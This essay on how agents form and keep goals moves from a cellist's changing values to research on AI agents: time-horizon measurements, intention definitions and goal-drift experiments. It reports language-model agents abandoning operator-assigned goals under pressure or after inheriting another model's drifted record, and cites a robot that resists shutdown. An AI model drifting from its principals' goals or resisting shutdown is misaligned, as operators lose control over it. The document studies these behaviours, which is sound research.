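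The model also assumes that there is a fixed answer to find. Callard might accept this, because she thinks aspiration is a kind of learning and that nobody can aspire to something that has no value. But Benson-Tilsen thinks that an agent whose values are ambiguous has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and so partly chooses its values. For example, if two fine cellists phrase the minuet differently, there may be nothing the woman could learn that would settle which of them she should play like.

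### Preferences that change

Alternatively, the woman's preferences may really change. Decision theorists distinguish changes in derived preferences from changes in fundamental ones. If you learn that a lottery ticket has won, you will come to prefer it, but only because you already preferred winning tickets to losing ones. A fundamental preference doesn't rest on any other preference.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we can explain people's behaviour without supposing that their fundamental preferences change. On their account, listening to music builds skill, so an hour of listening later yields more "music appreciation" than it did before. The listener wanted music appreciation all along and has only become more efficient at producing it. This is the side of Strawson's dilemma on which the woman acquires no new value.

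In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's model, a person's preferences can change when she starts to care about a property that didn't matter to her before. Suppose a listener is comparing two recordings, one accurate but lifeless, the other beautifully phrased but with some wrong notes. The model gives her a fixed ranking of sets of properties, which might put phrasing above accuracy and accuracy above neither. While she cares only about accuracy, she prefers the first recording. Once she cares about phrasing too, she prefers the second. This is a good description of learning to hear something, but because the ranking never changes, she must have ranked phrasing above accuracy before she could hear the phrasing. The model also doesn't explain what made her start to care.

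Sven Ove Hansson's logic of preference change takes one change as given and determines how the person's other preferences should adjust, usually by altering as few as possible. To predict whether a change will happen, a modeller can add one number for how firmly someone holds each preference and another for how intense an experience is. A preference changes only if the intensity is greater than the combined firmness of all the preferences the person would have to give up. Suppose a humiliating recital has an intensity of 7 and pushes people from the cello towards the choir. If one cellist holds her preference for the cello with a firmness of 8 and another holds hers with a firmness of 6, only the second gives up the cello. The difficulty is measuring intensity independently of its effects, since otherwise the modeller can choose the numbers only after seeing who gave up.

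This model also treats an inspiring lesson and a blow to the head alike, since either could push a preference in some direction with some intensity. It therefore runs into the other side of Strawson's dilemma, where the woman isn't the one who changes her values.

A modeller can't capture Callard's solution by having the woman maximise her future self's approval, because she might then choose flattery over study. Suppose a year of hard study would make her a better and more critical player who rated her own playing 5 out of 10, while a year of flattery would leave her playing as she does now but rating it 9. Richard Pettigrew proposes instead that people maximise a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. If the woman's present self gives the year of study 8 and the year of flattery 2, then equal weights for present and future produce 6.5 for study and 5.5 for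 flattery. She would then rightly choose study, but only because of the scores given by her present self, who doesn't yet know what musicianship is. Callard can say that the flattered self has no authority because she hasn't learned to value anything real. To use this answer, a modeller would first have to specify what is really valuable, as with Wolf's condition of worth.

### A new picture of the world

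The woman began by sorting performances into those with right notes and those with wrong notes. Now she also sorts them by phrasing, and her old goal doesn't mention phrasing. Peter de Blanc proposed a way to handle such changes in artificial agents in 2011. The agent looks for a translation between its old and new descriptions of the world that makes its acts have effects as similar as possible in both. It then carries its old utilities across:

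U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U_old(s)

Here φ(s | s′) is the degree to which the new state s′ corresponds to the old state s, and the sum is over all old states.

This translation works well for someone who wants to keep her cello dry and then learns that water is made of molecules, but less well for the woman's musical goal. If right notes were worth 10 to her and wrong notes 0, an accurate performance is still worth 10 whether it is shapely or lifeless, and a beautifully phrased one with a single slip is worth 0. The translation preserves her first-week goal exactly, because it assumes that her old utilities already covered everything of value.

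The student would do better to remember why she wanted to play the right notes. Perhaps she wanted to sound like a recording she loved. When she listens to it again, she can hear that she loved it partly for its phrasing, though she had no word for that at the time. Her goal then consists of an example and a habit of going back to it, which fits Wolfson's view that some acquaintance with music drives a student on. The modeller still has to assume that the recording is a good example, and needs a way to tell better interpretations of it from worse ones, since she might misinterpret it by deciding, for example, that she loved the tape hiss.

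### Is agency a confused concept?

Benson-Tilsen would see gaps like these as signs that researchers lack the right concepts. The online post *We are confused about agency* disputes the phrase in its title, putting the chance that "confused" is the wrong word at about 65%. It points out that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful ideas about agents, such as probability. It also compares agency to life, which has a few general principles and many different mechanisms. If agency is like that, there may be no single missing concept to find. The post recommends working on narrower puzzles, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it.

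One commenter objects that the limitations of expected utility suggest a better theory remains to be found, much as puzzles about space and time led to Einstein's. The post's writer replies that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but that for agents with limited time and memory, there may just be different models for different aspects of what they do.

Benson-Tilsen, also in the comments, replies that biologists before Darwin knew a great deal about living things but still lacked fundamental concepts. A complicated subject can still have deep principles. A laptop's operating system, for example, has to deal with keyboards, screens and memory, but its designers built it in layers that people can understand. Both sides agree that AI alignment needs concepts nobody has yet. Benson-Tilsen thinks these concepts are central to what a mind is, while the post's writer would rather study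 a specific problem, such as trust, directly.

The case for extending existing theory is stronger when its models make different predictions. Suppose the woman began to work on phrasing after her teacher's frown, and later learns that he had a toothache. If she had treated the frown as evidence about a fixed reward, she should go back to her drills. If it changed her preference directly, she will carry on singing. If it led her to hear a difference she had missed, she will also carry on, and will be able to pick out lifeless performances of pieces she has never heard. A teacher could test this by playing her a few recordings, without needing a new concept of agency. In a real student, though, evidence, preference and hearing probably change together, and none of these models describes how each affects the others.

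## Can projects be found in today's AI agents?

The woman has kept returning to the cello for two years, despite dull evenings, worn-out strings and a change in her idea of good playing. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that any system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks will show some of this persistence. Plans keep running into obstacles, and a system that switched to a new target at each one would seldom reach its original target. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. People don't think that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might begin to say so if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

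Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, replied that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If someone asks it about Y instead, it will plan for Y just as well. Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, so they have wants in Soares's sense, but whoever writes the prompt can change those wants.

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a plan for a large, surprising world in advance, so something has to keep responding to the surprises. One commenter answered that a person could ask the model for the next step each time. The person and the model together would then pursue a result for months, while the model only answered questions, like an employee who thinks about today's work and leaves the long-term aim to a manager. A defender of Soares said that this arrangement still wants something,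 and that how easily people can see and control what it wants is a separate matter.

That seems right about wants. But whether a goal is a project depends partly on how easily it can be replaced. If a stranger could hand the woman a note and make her care about the trombone instead of the cello, we would doubt that the cello had ever been her project.

### Longer tasks

AI agents now succeed at much longer tasks than when Soares made the claim. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with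 checkable answers.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

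If Soares is right, these agents have stronger wants in the behaviourist sense than earlier ones. Christiano's reply fits the figures equally well, because each agent receives its goal with the task and would have accepted a different one. The horizon also measures how long tasks take humans. A model may finish a 27-hour task much sooner, so completing it does not show that the model pursued a goal for 27 hours.

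Agents do less well when nobody can check success automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The woman's project is more like the work that can't be checked automatically, since part of it is finding out what musicianship is.

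### Reasons in a causal model

An agent can cause outcomes it didn't intend, so success alone doesn't show what it was trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intention by what would have made it act differently. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other act would make the other act just as good. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

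They state this in a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show how a decision affects events and how events affect the agent's utility. The agent can intend an event only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the event to its utility. Intended events include necessary means, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on, even if its designer never mentioned staying on. The diagram can show the world as the agent believes it to be, so Chisholm's nervous driver does not intend to kill the pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle.

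An agent may have several reasons for an act, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make another act at least as good if it produced them too. This solves the problem of the birthday party, where the simple counterfactual test counted neither of the woman's reasons. Suppose playing there is worth 5 to her for the music and 5 for the friendship, minus 4 for the effort, for a total of 6, and staying at home is worth 0. Staying at home would be worth only 5 if it also gave her one of these benefits, but 10 if it gave her both. It takes both to make staying at home at least as good as playing, so she intends both.

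The definition does less well with Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut and could also get a cream soda there. If the haircut is worth 5, the soda 2 and the trip -1, going is worth 6, while staying at home with a guaranteed haircut is worth 5. The definition therefore counts the soda as part of what he intends, though by assumption it isn't why he goes. If the soda were worth 0.5, it would not count. The definition depends on how much each outcome contributes to the choice, whereas Davidson asked which reason caused the choice.

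Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version and use it on language models. An observer changes the world and watches whether the agent adapts. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Real agents often don't meet these conditions. For example, an agent that fails to notice that the outcome is now guaranteed will carry on, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it had some other reason.

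Someone working overtime to buy an espresso machine would stop if they got the machine for free, but the woman would keep playing even after the pill gave her ten years' skill overnight. A modeller can therefore use this kind of test to distinguish her from the overtime worker, which wasn't possible with persistent goals in logic. But it is harder to use the test to identify what else she wants. The modeller could add the outcome "she has played this evening", but the test would then require a guarantee that she could achieve this by watching television, which makes little sense.

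### Scoring behaviour against an outcome

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted a way to examine an agent after it had caused harm, such as a driverless car that has hit a pedestrian. They compute the highest and lowest probability of the event that any reasonable policy would give, and see where the agent's own policy falls between them. The result is the intention quotient:

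ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as much as possible to prevent it. The difference P_max − P_min is the "scope of agency". If the scope is small, the agent could hardly affect the event, so the quotient is weak evidence. The score for a series of moments is an average of their quotients that gives more weight to moments with more scope.

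Suppose the man downstairs has a 90% chance of hearing the woman if she practises with the window open, 80% if she practises as usual, and none if she doesn't play. She practises as usual. The scope is 0.9 and the quotient is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the analyst counts any quotient above 0.75 as evidence of intention, she appears to be trying to make him listen.

On another evening he will not be home until nine. A woman who wanted him to hear would start after nine, with the same 90% chance of being heard. The cellist plays at seven, when the chance is zero, so her quotient is 0. The average over the two evenings is about 0.44, which is inconclusive, and more evenings like the second would lower it further. Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine altered scenarios like this only when the original one is inconclusive, so their procedure would have stopped at 0.89. Ward's definition avoids the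 mistake because she would still practise if the man were going to hear a cello anyway.

The quotient also requires an event that the agent might reach, so it suits the party in June better than playing the cello, which has no final state. An analyst could score a series of smaller events, such as practising each week, but would then have to decide which events make up the project.

### Goals as predictions

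An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can try several and keep whichever best predicts what the agent does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness based on this idea in 2024. Suppose an agent can move in four directions. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent gives each direction a 25% chance. If a forecaster who assumes the agent is heading for the exit gives each move it actually makes an 80% chance, the assumption improves the prediction by log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits per move. The observer has to restrict which goals to try, because the goal "do exactly what you did" would fit any behavior.

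An agent may also fail for lack of skill. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how fully language models use the abilities they have. If a model's separately tested skills should let it finish 80% of its tasks but it finishes only 60%, lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. The team found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

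Project Telos, a research group that tries to detect and measure goals in AI systems, also looks inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

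The tests with keys were more revealing. When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The woman also attends to things that bear on her project, but she would lose interest in a spare bow that fitted no instrument.

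They then trained a separate small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It classified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a lack of purpose. But some of that agreement must be luck, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

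A similar method found traces of plans. A decoder using the model's activity from before it began to reason predicted all of its next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the model had reasoned, the decoder was better at predicting the next move (66% compared with 42%) but worse at predicting long sequences. Nobody knows yet whether the model uses this information. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered its activity in every layer at once.

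### Keeping an assigned goal

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies longer runs than the few dozen moves a grid takes, using language models that manage a simulated investment fund. A standing instruction, the system prompt, told the model either to minimise the carbon emissions of its holdings or to maximise profit, and the two goals required different stocks. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pressed the model to pursue the other goal, without ordering it to. "Goal drift" is the resulting shift in behaviour. If a model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

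Drift over 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models when the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, but fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal". Emails worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful and harmless, for instance by mentioning pensioners.

In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, including some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking beforehand. Models more often failed by keeping the polluting stocks they already had while buying low-emission ones with new money.

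Arike and colleagues tested whether the models were losing track of an instruction far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that a model drifts partly because it copies whatever it seems to have been doing, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

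Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. None of these drifted beyond minor fluctuations when put under pressure for 30 quarters with a strongly worded prompt. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted, and gave its record to a newer model for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the old stocks.

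The ranking may already be out of date, since the models are from 2025 and each condition had only ten runs. The explanation by copying has held up better, since a model that resists 30 quarters of argument can still drift when shown a record of someone else's lapses. This kind of drift is hard to catch because each step looks plausible by itself, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Its remedy is to train a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works.

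Another remedy is to store the commitment outside the model. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code keeps the current plan and gives it to the language model. The agent never abandoned its plan while this plan store was on. With the store off, it departed at essentially every step from the plan that the full system would have made, but it could hardly have followed a plan it was not given. The comparison also rests on only two usable runs of one game with the store off, and no version of the agent completed a level. Still, it shows how completely an agent's persistence can depend on a part that an engineer can switch off.

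### Telling a project from an instruction

An agent that keeps an assigned goal for 64 quarters may only be following an instruction that stays in its context. To find a project, an experimenter would need to see behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain.

One sign of a project would be that the agent resumes it unprompted after an interruption. If the woman has flu for two weeks, she goes back to the cello without being told to. Of these experiments, the switch from profit back to emissions comes closest to testing this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at it, but the prompt had told the model in advance that it should switch back, and when. A stricter test would be to interrupt the agent with an unrelated job, say nothing about what should happen afterwards, and see whether it returns to what it was doing. The agent might reasonably keep notes, as people keep diaries, provided that it decided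 to write them.

There is better evidence that agents can find new means to a goal. METR's results are indirect evidence, since nobody completes a day's programming without getting around some obstacles. GPT-OSS-20B fetched a key when it needed one, although its prompt explained what keys were for. However, a capable system will look for another route simply because it was told to reach a result. Finding one is therefore good evidence that an agent wants something in Soares's sense, but weak evidence that it has a project.

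Resistance to temptation is the feature of projects that experimenters have tested most directly. The newer models passed when the temptation was a stream of emails, but several failed when it was a bad example. In the 2025 comparison of two prompts, the older models resisted much better with the one that told them to ignore everything else, which suggests that their firmness came largely from the instruction. That makes it harder to attribute a project to them, since Betzler's Anna doesn't need anyone to tell her that the rainforest matters more than a job offer from a logging company.

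The hardest sign to test is revising a plan while keeping its point. The woman stopped aiming only at right notes because she saw what they were for. In the investment experiments, the prompt specified the change of plan, so no model had to work out when one was needed. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from plans they have declared, but a departure may or may not serve the plan's purpose. An experimenter could give an agent a research question that turns out to rest on a mistake halfway through the work. An agent that was only following the instruction might answer the question as written, while one that understood the point of the instruction would look for the nearest question worth answering. Models did poorly at designing tests for METR, which suggests that they would find this difficult.

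A project should also outlast the instruction that began it. Menon and colleagues came close to testing this when they told models to maximise profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make it appear that the goal had always been low emissions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, although the prompt no longer included that goal. Either commitment to profit or copying their own earlier trades could explain this. As with the rat in the maze, an experimenter could tell a goal from a habit by removing from the market every stock the model has been buying and seeing whether it looks for another way to make a profit.
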